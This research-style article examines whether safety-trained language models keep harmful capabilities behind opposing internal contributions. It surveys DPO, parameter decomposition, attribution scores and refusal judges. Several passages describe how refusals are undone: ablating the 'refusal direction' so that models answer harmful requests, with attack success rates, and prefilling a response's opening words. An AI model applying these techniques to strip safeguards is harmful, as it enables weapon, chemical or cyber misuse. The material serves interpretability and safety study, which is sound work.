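# Safety Behavior as Cancellation Between Opposing Parameters in Language Models

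## How safety training acts on a language model

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for instructions to build a weapon. Before this training, the model often continues such a request with an answer, and afterwards it usually declines. This change in behavior does not show what happened inside the network. The ability to answer may be gone, it may be present but switched off, or it may be active but outweighed by something else. The refusal looks the same in each case, but the difference can appear when someone alters the model. An outweighed ability can return as soon as the opposing part is removed, while the model would have to learn an erased ability again.

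Researchers have not settled whether safety training changes a model's outputs without fully changing the underlying representations. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies on evaluation and safety, treats this idea as a hypothesis that has to be tested model by model.

### From pretraining to refusal

During pretraining, the developer runs a language model over an enormous body of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its computations, so that it gives more probability to whichever token (a word or piece of a word) comes next. The result is called the base model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) with 501.3 billion parameters, pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The training objective does not distinguish chemistry that helps a student from chemistry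 that helps a poisoner, since predicting either kind of passage well lowers the error. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) starts from the resulting problem that open-weight models can acquire knowledge that could enable biological, chemical or cyber misuse.

A developer can try to keep harmful knowledge out of a model by removing documents before pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested whether a model trained without documents flagged for biological-threat content durably lacks that knowledge. Filters in ordinary use can be much less specific. Reflection, for example, removed duplicates, personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable material from Beam's corpus, but deferred filtering for individual kinds of harm until later models. Removing a capability after pretraining is also hard because, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), models are not organized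 in a way that suits precise removal. Developers therefore rely mostly on training that changes what the model does with what it has learned.

Safety training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. The developer continues training the model to predict the next token, but now on example conversations in which the assistant refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones helpfully.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often comes next. People compare pairs of responses, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict their preferences. The developer then has the language model generate responses and uses an algorithm to adjust its parameters, making it more likely to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

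Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a simpler alternative that needs no separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, give its loss, the quantity that training drives down, as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(x,y_+) - r(x,y_-)\,]\big), \qquad r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

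$x$ is the prompt, $y_+$ the preferred response and $y_-$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss reacts. For a harmful prompt, $y_+$ would be a refusal and $y_-$ the harmful answer. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely, relative to the harmful answer, than it was at the start. No term in the loss measures whether the network can still compute the harmful answer.

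These steps produce the aligned model. Recent recipes follow the same outline but often replace the human raters with another model. Reflection had one model write reasoning with the company's safety policy in view, and a judge model removed examples that helped with harm or refused something harmless. Reflection then fine-tuned a separate safety model on the remaining examples without showing it the policy text, so the model had to supply the principles itself. During the reinforcement learning that followed, a judge model rewarded refusing or redirecting harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The two aims conflicted. This phase raised the safety model's refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms but cut its compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. Reflection then merged the safety model with a more capable one, and reports that the finished model, Beam, refuses or redirects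 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones.

### Why the weights may move only a little

RLHF commonly includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

This is how much more probable the model in training makes its own responses than the starting model did, averaged over those responses. It equals zero when the two models behave identically. A change in behavior is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the reward by more than it raises the penalty, and a change that earns no reward, such as altering how the model explains photosynthesis, only adds to the penalty. Since the starting parameters incur no penalty, good solutions tend to lie near them. DPO's loss limits change in a similar way through $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.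 Once training has raised the probability of the preferred response enough relative to the rejected one, $\sigma$ flattens out and the updates to the weights shrink.

Measurements show that the changes are small. Yang and colleagues used DPO to train GPT-2 Medium, Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to produce less toxic text. Feed-forward neurons add vectors to the network's running state, and the cosine similarity between these vectors before and after training was 0.99, where 1 means no change in direction. The researchers think the KL penalty is the likely reason the vectors changed so little.

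That reason now looks doubtful, or at least incomplete. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, in which they include DPO. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of parameters had stayed the same to within a tiny tolerance, whereas supervised fine-tuning had left only 6% to 15% unchanged. They then trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with and without the penalty. The unchanged share was 69.8% with it and 68.8% without it, so the penalty had almost no effect on how many parameters changed. That depended more on whether the training text resembled what the model would already have written. DPO on unfamiliar text changed more than 90% of the parameters.

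Several of those checkpoints were trained on mathematics, so the percentages do not directly measure the effect of safety training. They also show only how many parameters changed, not how much they changed. Still, together with the 0.99 figure, they make it unlikely that training rebuilds the whole network, at least with reinforcement learning and DPO. Erasure remains possible, since small changes to many weights can add up.

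### A transformer as a sum

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and one feature of that design makes the idea of outweighing precise. For each token of the input, a transformer keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the state after $L$ layers as

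$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\big(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\big)$$

where $h_0$ represents the input token. The term $\text{Attn}_k$ is the output of the attention heads in layer $k$, which mainly carry information from one token's position to another. The term $\text{MLP}_k$ is the output of the layer's feed-forward network, which transforms the information at a single position and often supplies facts.

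The feed-forward term is itself a sum over neurons. In the notation of Yang and colleagues,

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i\,v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(k_i\cdot x)$$

Neuron $i$ compares the incoming vector $x$ with its own vector $k_i$. A nonlinear function $\sigma$, not necessarily the one in the DPO loss, turns the result into a single number, the activation $m_i$. The neuron then multiplies its output vector $v_i$ by $m_i$ and adds the product to the residual stream. Llama, Gemma and Mistral models compute $m_i$ in a slightly more complicated way, but the sum has the same form.

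The network compares the final residual stream with one vector for each token in its vocabulary, which gives each token a score called a logit. Tokens with higher logits are more probable. Because the stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum of contributions. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, express a neuron's direct contribution to the logit of token $t$ as its activation times the inner product of its output vector with the vector for $t$. The inner product is positive if the output vector points toward the token's vector and negative if it points away. Some activation functions also yield negative activations, which reverse the sign of the contribution.

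Suppose three components contribute +3, +2 and −6 to the logit of "Sure", a likely first word of a compliant answer to a harmful request. The total is −1. Contributions of 0, 0 and −1 give the same total, so an observer who sees only the output cannot tell the two cases apart. Removing the third component raises the total to +5 in the first case but only to 0 in the second. Cancellation is the claim that refusals in aligned models resemble the first case, in which positive and negative contributions offset each other.

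Real networks depart from this arithmetic in two ways. A normalization step rescales the residual stream before the final comparison, though for any one input this mostly reweights the contributions. More seriously, later layers compute their outputs from what earlier layers have added, so removing a component also changes the contributions of later layers.

In the formula, the vectors $k_i$ and $v_i$ consist of parameters, which stay the same for every prompt once training ends, while the activation $m_i$ depends on the input. A neuron adds nothing on a prompt where its activation is zero, even if its output vector strongly favors a harmful answer. Safety training changes only the parameters, but a slight change to an early layer can shift activations throughout the rest of the network. Finding the old vectors intact after training therefore doesn't show that they still affect the model's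 output.

### Ways of testing what a component does

Ablation means setting a component's contribution to zero and observing how the behavior changes. If refusals stop, they depended on that component. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary choice, because it may not be a neutral value for the network. Many researchers therefore substitute the component's average activation. Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. Ahmad and colleagues describe parts of a network that counteract a component in normal operation and do so less when it is removed, so some of the behavior survives.

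Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the value that it takes on a different input. For components $S$ and input $x$, Barez and colleagues define the effect as

$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S\leftarrow \tilde h]})\big)$$

where $f$ is the model, $\tilde h$ the substituted activation and $M$ some measure of the output. In work on refusal, $M$ might be the refusal gap: the score of refusal-opening tokens minus the score of compliance-opening tokens at the first position of the response. A researcher could copy an activation from a harmless prompt into the run on a harmful one and see how far the gap falls. The answer need not agree with ablation. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for a simplified model that when several components carry the same signal, patching any one of them can flip the output although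 removing any one of them does not.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, for example to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Its weights define a direction in activation space. Much of the research on refusal concerns a similar direction, called the refusal direction, along which refused and answered prompts differ on average. A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but showing that the model uses it requires an intervention. Yang and colleagues, whose toxicity probes all exceeded 91% accuracy, subtracted the probe's direction from the activations and found that toxicity fell.

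In prefilling, the experimenter supplies the opening words of a response and the model continues from them, which requires no access to the network's internals. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites earlier work finding that the changes from safety training are concentrated in the first few tokens of a response, which is why prefilling is of interest. If a model refuses when it generates its own opening but gives a competent harmful answer after a supplied one, it evidently still has the ability to produce that answer. Developers have begun to train against this. Beam's safety data include conversations whose earlier turns already contain harmful text, and the model learns to refuse when continuing them.

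### Counting refusals

Most experiments on refusal report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that the model answers instead of refusing. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use the term "judge" for whatever decides which responses count as answers, whether it is a person, a list of phrases or another language model. They argue that rates from different studies are often not comparable because the studies define them differently. For example, one study may count the best of many sampled responses and another a single response.

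The judge that takes the least compute searches for keywords. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) labels a response a success for the attacker if it has at least ten characters and contains none of 30 refusal phrases (error messages count as refusals). This method mistakes an apology followed by full instructions for a refusal, and it misses refusals in unusual words. Language models are better judges, but they aren't neutral. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) checked its main judge, Llama Guard 3, against 97 responses on which two human raters agreed. The judge labeled five safe responses harmful and no harmful responses safe. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that, across several languages, people and a model judge disagreed about refusal in 8% of tasks.

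*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of judge matters. Eight automatic judges rated the same 1,040 responses, which Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct had produced under one kind of prompt attack. The success rate for a single model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator's labels gave 4.2% and 5.0% for the two models. One judge's ratings gave 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3. Another's gave 3.5% and 7.7%, partly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. The human labels came from one person, so they are more a reference point than a ground truth, but the two judges ranked the models in opposite orders regardless of those labels.

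Wan and colleagues also tested an intervention on the models' activations, and all eight judges ranked it above the prompt attack by 58 to 91 percentage points. An effect that large holds up when the judge changes, but a difference of two or three points between models may be due to the choice of judge.

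## Cancellation, gating, dampening and erasure

An attack success rate measures only a network's outputs. To find out whether a refusal is the net result of opposing contributions, a researcher has to divide the network into parts and measure what each does on a given prompt. Neurons and attention heads, the obvious parts, are poorly suited to this because one neuron often takes part in several unrelated computations and one computation is often spread over several heads. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find better parts by dividing the weights themselves.

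### Writing the weights as a sum

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix $W$ of a small language model as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each term $u_c v_c^\top$ takes the incoming vector's component along $v_c$ and writes a proportional amount along $u_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. A matrix has infinitely many such decompositions, so the method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), searches for one in which any given input needs as few terms as possible.

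That requires a definition of "needs". VPD gives every component $c$ an importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1 on input $x$, following a definition from Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*:

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad f(x\mid m)\approx f(x)\quad\text{for every choice of } r_c\in[0,1]$$

Here $m_c$ is a factor that multiplies component $c$, and $f(x)$ is the output of the intact network. A component with importance 1 always keeps its full strength. A component with importance 0 may take any strength from 0 to 1, and the output must stay the same whatever strengths the other unimportant components take. So a component is unimportant only if removing it along with any combination of other unimportant components leaves the output unchanged.

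A looser test would remove all the unimportant components at once and check the output once. The two tests give different results for components that cancel. Suppose one component adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both can count as unimportant under the looser test. Removing either one alone shifts the output by 5, so both count as important under the strict test.

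Bushnaq and colleagues justify the strict test with a contrived decomposition. For every training input, it has an invented component that reproduces the network's output on that input by itself and is rated important only there. One leftover component makes them all sum to the network's real weights. This decomposition passes the looser test on every training input, but it is only a lookup table, which someone could build without looking inside the network. The strict test rejects it because removing only some of the invented components lets the remaining ones interfere with the output. Passing the strict test also means that explanations can be combined. If one set of components accounts for one input and another set for a second, the two sets together should still give the right output on both.

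Using the looser test for refusals would be a bad mistake because it could discard a promoting component and a suppressing component as a pair. The resulting description of the model would omit its ability to answer a harmful request.

VPD can't test every combination of supposedly unimportant components, so it samples some at random and searches for others that do as much damage as possible. The published decomposition is only partly robust to this search. The KL divergence between the altered and intact models' outputs was 0.83 after 20 steps but 40.2 after 320. Some combinations can still severely distort the output, and opposing pairs that the method missed could be among them. The researchers do not aim for complete robustness, because a long enough search can also exploit accidental noise in parts of the network that do nothing useful.

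### Four accounts of a refusal

Let $s(x)$ be the refusal gap on a harmful prompt $x$ with its sign reversed, so that the model tends to answer when $s$ is above zero and to refuse when it is below. Leaving other influences aside,

$$s(x) = P(x) + N(x)$$

where $P(x)$ is the total contribution of the promoting components, called subset A from here on, and $N(x)$ is the total contribution of the suppressing components, subset B. $P_0(x)$ is what the promoting components contributed in the base model on the same prompt.

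Under cancellation, $P(x)$ is still well above zero during a refusal, and $N(x)$ is negative and larger in magnitude. A and B are active on the same prompt at the same time.

Under gating, $P(x) = G(x)\,P_0(x)$, where $G$ is 0 when the model refuses and 1 when it answers. A's weights are intact, but A contributes nothing during a refusal because another component, the gate, keeps it inactive.

Dampening means that $P(x) = \alpha P_0(x)$ for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A keeps its weights here too, but small changes spread across the network have lowered its activations, and no single switch would raise them again.

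Erasure means training has altered A itself, so $P(x)$ is zero for any input that reaches A. The model would have to learn the capability again.

Researchers sometimes use the word "gate" more loosely than this. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) uses it in describing an attention head at an intermediate layer of Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B that starts a refusal, and later heads that amplify it. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also calls refusal a gate. Both use the word to describe how a refusal comes about. The promoting components might become inactive once the gate acts, or they might stay active and be outweighed by the amplified refusal signal, which would be cancellation.

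### One refusal, worked four ways

Suppose A adds 5 to the score and B subtracts 8. The total is −3, so the model refuses. Without A, the score falls to −8 and the model refuses more firmly. Without B, it rises to 5 and the model answers. Without either, it is 0, which favors neither refusing nor answering.

Exact cancellation would not be enough for a refusal. If B contributed only −5, the score would be 0 and the model could either comply or refuse. B or something else has to supply the remaining −3. Part of that contribution has to make the words of a refusal more likely, because making "Sure" less likely does not by itself make "I can't help with that" the most likely opening.

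The other accounts can produce the same −3. Under gating, B could hold A at 0 and add −3 in favor of refusing. Removing A would then change nothing. Removing B would eliminate the −3 and open the gate, so A would contribute +5 and the model would answer.

Under dampening, suppose A's contribution falls from +5 to +1 and B contributes −4. Removing A lowers the score slightly, from −3 to −4. Removing B raises it to +1, which is enough to make the model answer but much less than the base model's +5.

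Under erasure, A contributes 0 and B contributes −3. Removing B brings the score to 0. The model may stop refusing, but its answers will lack the harmful substance. A keyword judge would still count those answers as successful attacks.

| Account | A during a refusal | Score without B | Score without A | Score without both | Retraining that restores the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Active (+5) | +5, full answer | −8, firmer refusal | 0 | Little: weaken B |
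| Gating | Inactive (0) | +5, full answer | −3, no change | 0 | Little: open the gate |
| Dampening | Weakly active (+1) | +1, weak or unreliable answer | −4, slightly firmer refusal | 0 | Little to moderate: raise A's activations |
| Erasure | No working A (0) | 0, no competent answer | −3, no change | 0 | Much: learn the capability again |

Removing B gives the same result under cancellation and gating. An experiment that disables a refusal component and gets competent harmful answers is therefore good evidence against erasure, but it fits cancellation and gating equally well. Quick recovery under retraining is even less specific, since three of the four accounts predict it. Cancellation and gating differ in whether A is active while the model refuses. Removing A can also distinguish them if B stays the same, since the table then gives −8 in one case and −3 in the other. But B often may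 not stay the same, for reasons given below.

To measure A's activity, a researcher first has to find A. The natural place to look is where the model does answer, for instance after prefilling or in the base model. The researcher then measures the same components on prompts that the model refuses. The position in the text also matters. A component that supplies the fourth step of a set of instructions may be inactive at the first word of any response, so finding it inactive there is weak evidence for gating.

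Which of the four accounts a researcher reports can also depend on the layers measured. Suppose an early component writes +5 along some direction of the residual stream, a later one writes −5 along the same direction, and a third, later still, would turn that direction into the words of an answer. The third component receives nothing along that direction and stays inactive. A researcher who looks only at the third component will report gating, while one who looks at the first two will report cancellation. Bushnaq and colleagues face a related difficulty and distinguish two meanings of "active", because a component can respond strongly to its input and still have little importance for the output if others suppress its effect later. Researchers who argue for one of the four accounts should therefore specify the layers at which it holds.

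### Scores with a sign

Decomposing a whole network is expensive, so researchers who study larger models often score single weights instead. Let $\ell = -\log p(y\mid x)$ be the loss on a response $y$ to prompt $x$, which is low when the model finds $y$ probable. Setting a weight $w$ to zero changes the loss by approximately

$$\Delta(w) = -w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}$$

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with $w$, and $-w$ is the change that would set the weight to zero. If $y$ is a harmful answer, a positive $\Delta(w)$ means removing the weight would make that answer less likely, so the weight promotes it, while a negative value means the weight suppresses it.

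*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026), a study of why models defer to users' false beliefs, uses this convention. Orgad and colleagues leave out the minus sign when they score weights on harmful responses, so in their work the promoting weights have negative scores. They set only the promoting weights to zero.

An unsigned score, $|w\,\partial\ell/\partial w|$, loses this distinction. If two weights have signed scores of +0.4 and −0.4, their unsigned scores are equal, so a researcher who removes the highest-scoring weights will remove both, with a predicted net effect of zero. The researcher might then conclude that neither weight mattered. Ranking by signed score puts the two weights at opposite ends.

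Unsigned scores are appropriate for finding weights that support ordinary, harmless behavior, where the goal is to avoid a large change in either direction. Both studies take absolute values for this purpose. Averaging signed scores, however, can hide a weight's effect, because a weight that promotes the answer on half the prompts and suppresses it on the other half averages to zero.

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) shows how much the sign of a contribution can matter. In a 12-layer model with the architecture of GPT-2 small, a median of 53 components accounted for 90% of the net contribution to the predicted token. Reaching 90% of the total absolute contribution, which ignores sign, took 23,971 components for the same predictions. Across 18 models, contributions against the predicted token summed to a median of seven times the net. The predictions were on ordinary text, so a large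 opposing total is not evidence of safety training. Linking opposition to safety training requires a comparison, such as the same prompts in the base model or harmless prompts in the aligned one.

Researchers can also assign signs to whole attention heads. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) scores each head in reasoning models by how much its output pushes the model toward refusing or complying, and finds a small number that push strongly against refusal.

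The choice of text limits what we can learn from a score about the four accounts. The loss on a harmful response is a sum over its tokens, and the model predicts each token given the earlier ones. Most of the sum therefore measures support for continuing a harmful answer already begun, much as prefilling does. A weight with a strong promoting score is a good candidate for A, but we cannot tell from the score whether the weight has any effect while the model is refusing.

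### What the linear estimate leaves out

The score follows a straight line from the weight's present value to zero, while the real loss may curve. For a set of weights removed together, Shapira and colleagues give the next term of the expansion as

$$\tfrac12\sum_{w} w^2 H_{ww} + \tfrac12\sum_{w\neq v} w\,v\,H_{wv}$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss. The first sum corrects for curvature along each weight separately. The second covers interactions, and here the single scores can mislead badly. Two weights with small scores may have a large joint effect, and two with large scores may do the same job, so that removing both costs hardly more than removing one. Shapira and colleagues use the scores only to choose candidates and take their causal evidence from setting those weights to zero and rerunning the model.

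Gating is a hard case for the linear estimate. If a closed gate holds a neuron's activation at exactly zero, small changes to the weights of its output vector have no effect, so their gradient and score are both zero, however much they would contribute with the gate open. On the text of a refusal, an intact but gated component can therefore look the same as an erased one. Saturated attention causes a milder version of the problem. When a head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, gradients tend to understate the effect of removing its input, as Bushnaq and colleagues note.

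Removing components can raise every logit at once, because it shrinks the residual stream and the final normalization then divides by a smaller number. The logit for "Sure" might rise for this reason alone. In GPT-2, Oskin found that the ratio of actual to predicted damage was negative in raw logits, which makes no sense for a measure of damage. Oskin corrects for this by subtracting the logit of the strongest competing token, which cancels any shift common to all tokens. The refusal gap is also a difference, so it cancels such shifts too.

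The refusal gap grows by the same amount whether the compliance words lose support or the refusal words gain it, so it can't distinguish the two. Oskin looked for components that specifically suppress a losing token, using pairs of contexts that end in the same four tokens but lead to different predictions, and found none. The losing token still received a positive net contribution in at least 95% of pairs, and the winner received more, by a median of three to five logits. If refusals work this way, A stays active and nothing subtracts from the compliance words, but the refusal words receive more support. This still counts as cancellation on the refusal gap, where the two contributions offset each other, but it is a weaker claim than that B pushes the compliance words down. Measuring the compliance logit by itself, with a correction for normalization, would help show whether the compliance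 words are suppressed or the refusal words just receive more support.

### Components that compensate

Removing a component avoids the linear approximation, but the rest of the network can compensate for the removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one attention layer caused another layer to compensate, and that late feed-forward layers normally lower the logit of the most likely token. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) tested individual attention heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens and found imperfect compensation for many heads in later layers. In Oskin's 12-layer model, removing the components that contributed most to a token lowered its logit by only 42% to 50% of the sum of their contributions.

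One explanation is that the network contains backups that do nothing until they are needed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies a well-known task in which GPT-2 small has to choose which of two people's names completes a sentence. Three attention heads are mainly responsible for choosing the name. The margin between the right and the wrong name is originally 2.57, and ablating these heads changes it by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensate. Ablating all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as their individual effects would suggest. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact network as a component that does nothing. The only way to find such a backup is to remove the primary components first and then test which others have become important.

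The joint effect of two components beyond their separate effects is

$$I_{AB} = \delta_{AB} - \delta_A - \delta_B$$

where $\delta$ is the intact score minus the score after removal. In the worked example, cancellation gives $\delta_A = 5$, $\delta_B = -8$ and $\delta_{AB} = -3$, so $I_{AB} = 0$ and the contributions simply add. Gating gives $\delta_A = 0$, $\delta_B = -8$ and $\delta_{AB} = -3$, so $I_{AB} = 5$. Dampening and erasure both give 0. It looks as though three removals would be enough to identify gating without measuring any activations.

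Counterweights, the components that Ahmad and colleagues found already opposing others in the intact network, spoil this test. The researchers changed the signal in a main component gradually instead of deleting it, in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. A strength $\lambda$ of +1 was the natural signal, 0 was neutral and −1 was the signal of the opposite answer. The contribution of a later component $r$ then followed

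$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

A component with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight. It opposes the main component in proportion to that component's signal, so its opposition shrinks as the signal weakens. A dormant backup would instead stay flat as the signal weakened, then switch on. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at other strengths fairly well. These components were selected for their links to words for truth and falsity, so the proportions do not describe whole networks. In the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same linear law. All seven were counterweights, which suggests that these heads were already opposing the main component rather than lying dormant.

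Now suppose that B partly counteracts A. It contributes −3 on its own and also subtracts whatever A adds. With A at +5, B contributes −8 and the score is −3, as in the original example of cancellation. If A is removed, B's contribution returns to −3 and the score does not change. Removing B gives a score of +5, and removing both gives 0. These results match the gating row of the table, and $I_{AB}$ is again 5, although A was fully active throughout the refusal. No combination of these removals can distinguish this kind of cancellation from gating, so A's activity and contribution have to be measured in the intact model.

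Ahmad and colleagues did not study refusals, and the base versions of their models also had counterweights, so counterweights can form without safety training. But it is ordinary for a network to contain a suppressing component that takes the promoting signal as input, so the problem is hard to dismiss.

Backup components can cause a different error. If another suppressing component takes over after a researcher removes B, the model keeps refusing, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the capability is gone.

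### How far decomposition has reached

The VPD model has 67 million parameters and four layers. Reflection's Beam is about 7,500 times larger. The decomposition allowed 38,912 components and used about 10,000, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token. The researchers trained the model on a subset of the Pile, a public collection of text, without any safety training, so it has no trained refusals to explain.

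*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) describes that model as the largest to have been fully decomposed. Its method, targeted parameter decomposition, breaks down only what the network uses on a chosen set of inputs, and a catch-all component in each weight matrix takes everything else. Running ordinary text alongside the chosen inputs helps keep the recovered components from interfering with unrelated behavior. For code in the web-styling language CSS, this took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and yielded 1,638 components. In a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings, Vigouroux and Sharkey used the method to remove the model's memory of two stock abbreviations in Python code and, in another test, to swap them, with little effect on other text.

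Harmful requests could serve as the chosen inputs in the same way. Compensation would be a problem here too. Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that when several mechanisms do the same job, the method may recover only some of them and leave the others in the catch-all. For refusal, the method could find one suppressing component and miss its backup.

Larger models have so far been decomposed only in part. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decompose selected weight matrices. They compare their method with others on one matrix from each of GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. For the name-completion task, they also link components from attention heads in several layers into a circuit. Such links could show whether suppressing components in one layer oppose promoting components in another. No decomposition of refusal in a safety-trained model appears to have been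 published, so the candidates for A and B in such models come from coarser methods, which identify directions in activation space, neurons, attention heads or individually scored weights.

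## Refusal as a direction in the model's activations

Researchers can look for a pattern in the residual stream, to which all of a network's components add, instead of dividing the network into those components. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that a single direction in this stream largely controls whether a chat model refuses. Much of the later research on refusal starts from that result, although several studies have complicated it.

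Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream after the instruction had ended but before the response began. At a given layer and token position, the difference in means is

$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{harmful}}} h(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{harmless}}} h(x)$$

where $h(x)$ is the residual stream on prompt $x$. The vector $r$ points from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one. Every layer and position gives a different candidate, so the researchers kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts while changing other behavior little.

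To remove the direction, they used a projection called directional ablation:

$$h' = h - \hat r\,(\hat r^\top h)$$

Here $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length 1, and $\hat r^\top h$ is the component of $h$ along $\hat r$. The subtraction sets that component to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to $\hat r$ unchanged. The researchers did this at every layer and token so that no layer could restore the component. In the opposite experiment, they added $r$ to the residual stream at one layer.

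### Thirteen chat models

The 13 models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Unaltered, they refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusal rates, and the models produced unsafe answers. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B refused to describe the health benefits of yoga and answered that yoga could be dangerous.

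For six of the models, Arditi and colleagues also report attack success rates on 159 harmful requests, as judged by a classifier. Some of these runs included the model's default system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation.

| Model | Unaltered, with system prompt | Direction removed, with system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
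| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The Llama-2 results are hard to reconcile with the idea that one direction accounts for all of refusal. Even with the direction removed from every layer, the 70-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to only 4.4% of the requests when its system prompt was included, so other directions must also have limited its compliance. Llama-2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's is minimal, but further tests by Arditi and colleagues suggest that this difference does not fully explain the gap between the two model families. The families may respond differently to system prompts in general.

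Removing the direction did little damage to general ability. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of knowledge, science questions and grade-school mathematics changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods, where scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. This may be because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse.

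### More than one direction

A difference in means is a single vector, so the method could not have revealed a second direction at the same layer and position. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead used gradient descent to search for directions whose removal leads the model to answer harmful requests and whose addition leads it to refuse harmless ones. Their objective also penalized changes to the model's output on harmless prompts.

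The search found whole cones of such directions. A cone consists of all the sums

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

of $n$ perpendicular vectors, leaving out zero itself. Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models had cones of up to five dimensions. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, especially in the smaller Qwen models.

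The directions in a cone might still act on a single mechanism. Removing one of two perpendicular directions leaves the other unchanged at that layer, but later layers can mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means. When they removed it, the difference-in-means signal weakened in later layers, and removing the difference in means weakened the other direction's signal in the same way. They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence, under which removing either direction must leave the other's strength unchanged at every layer.

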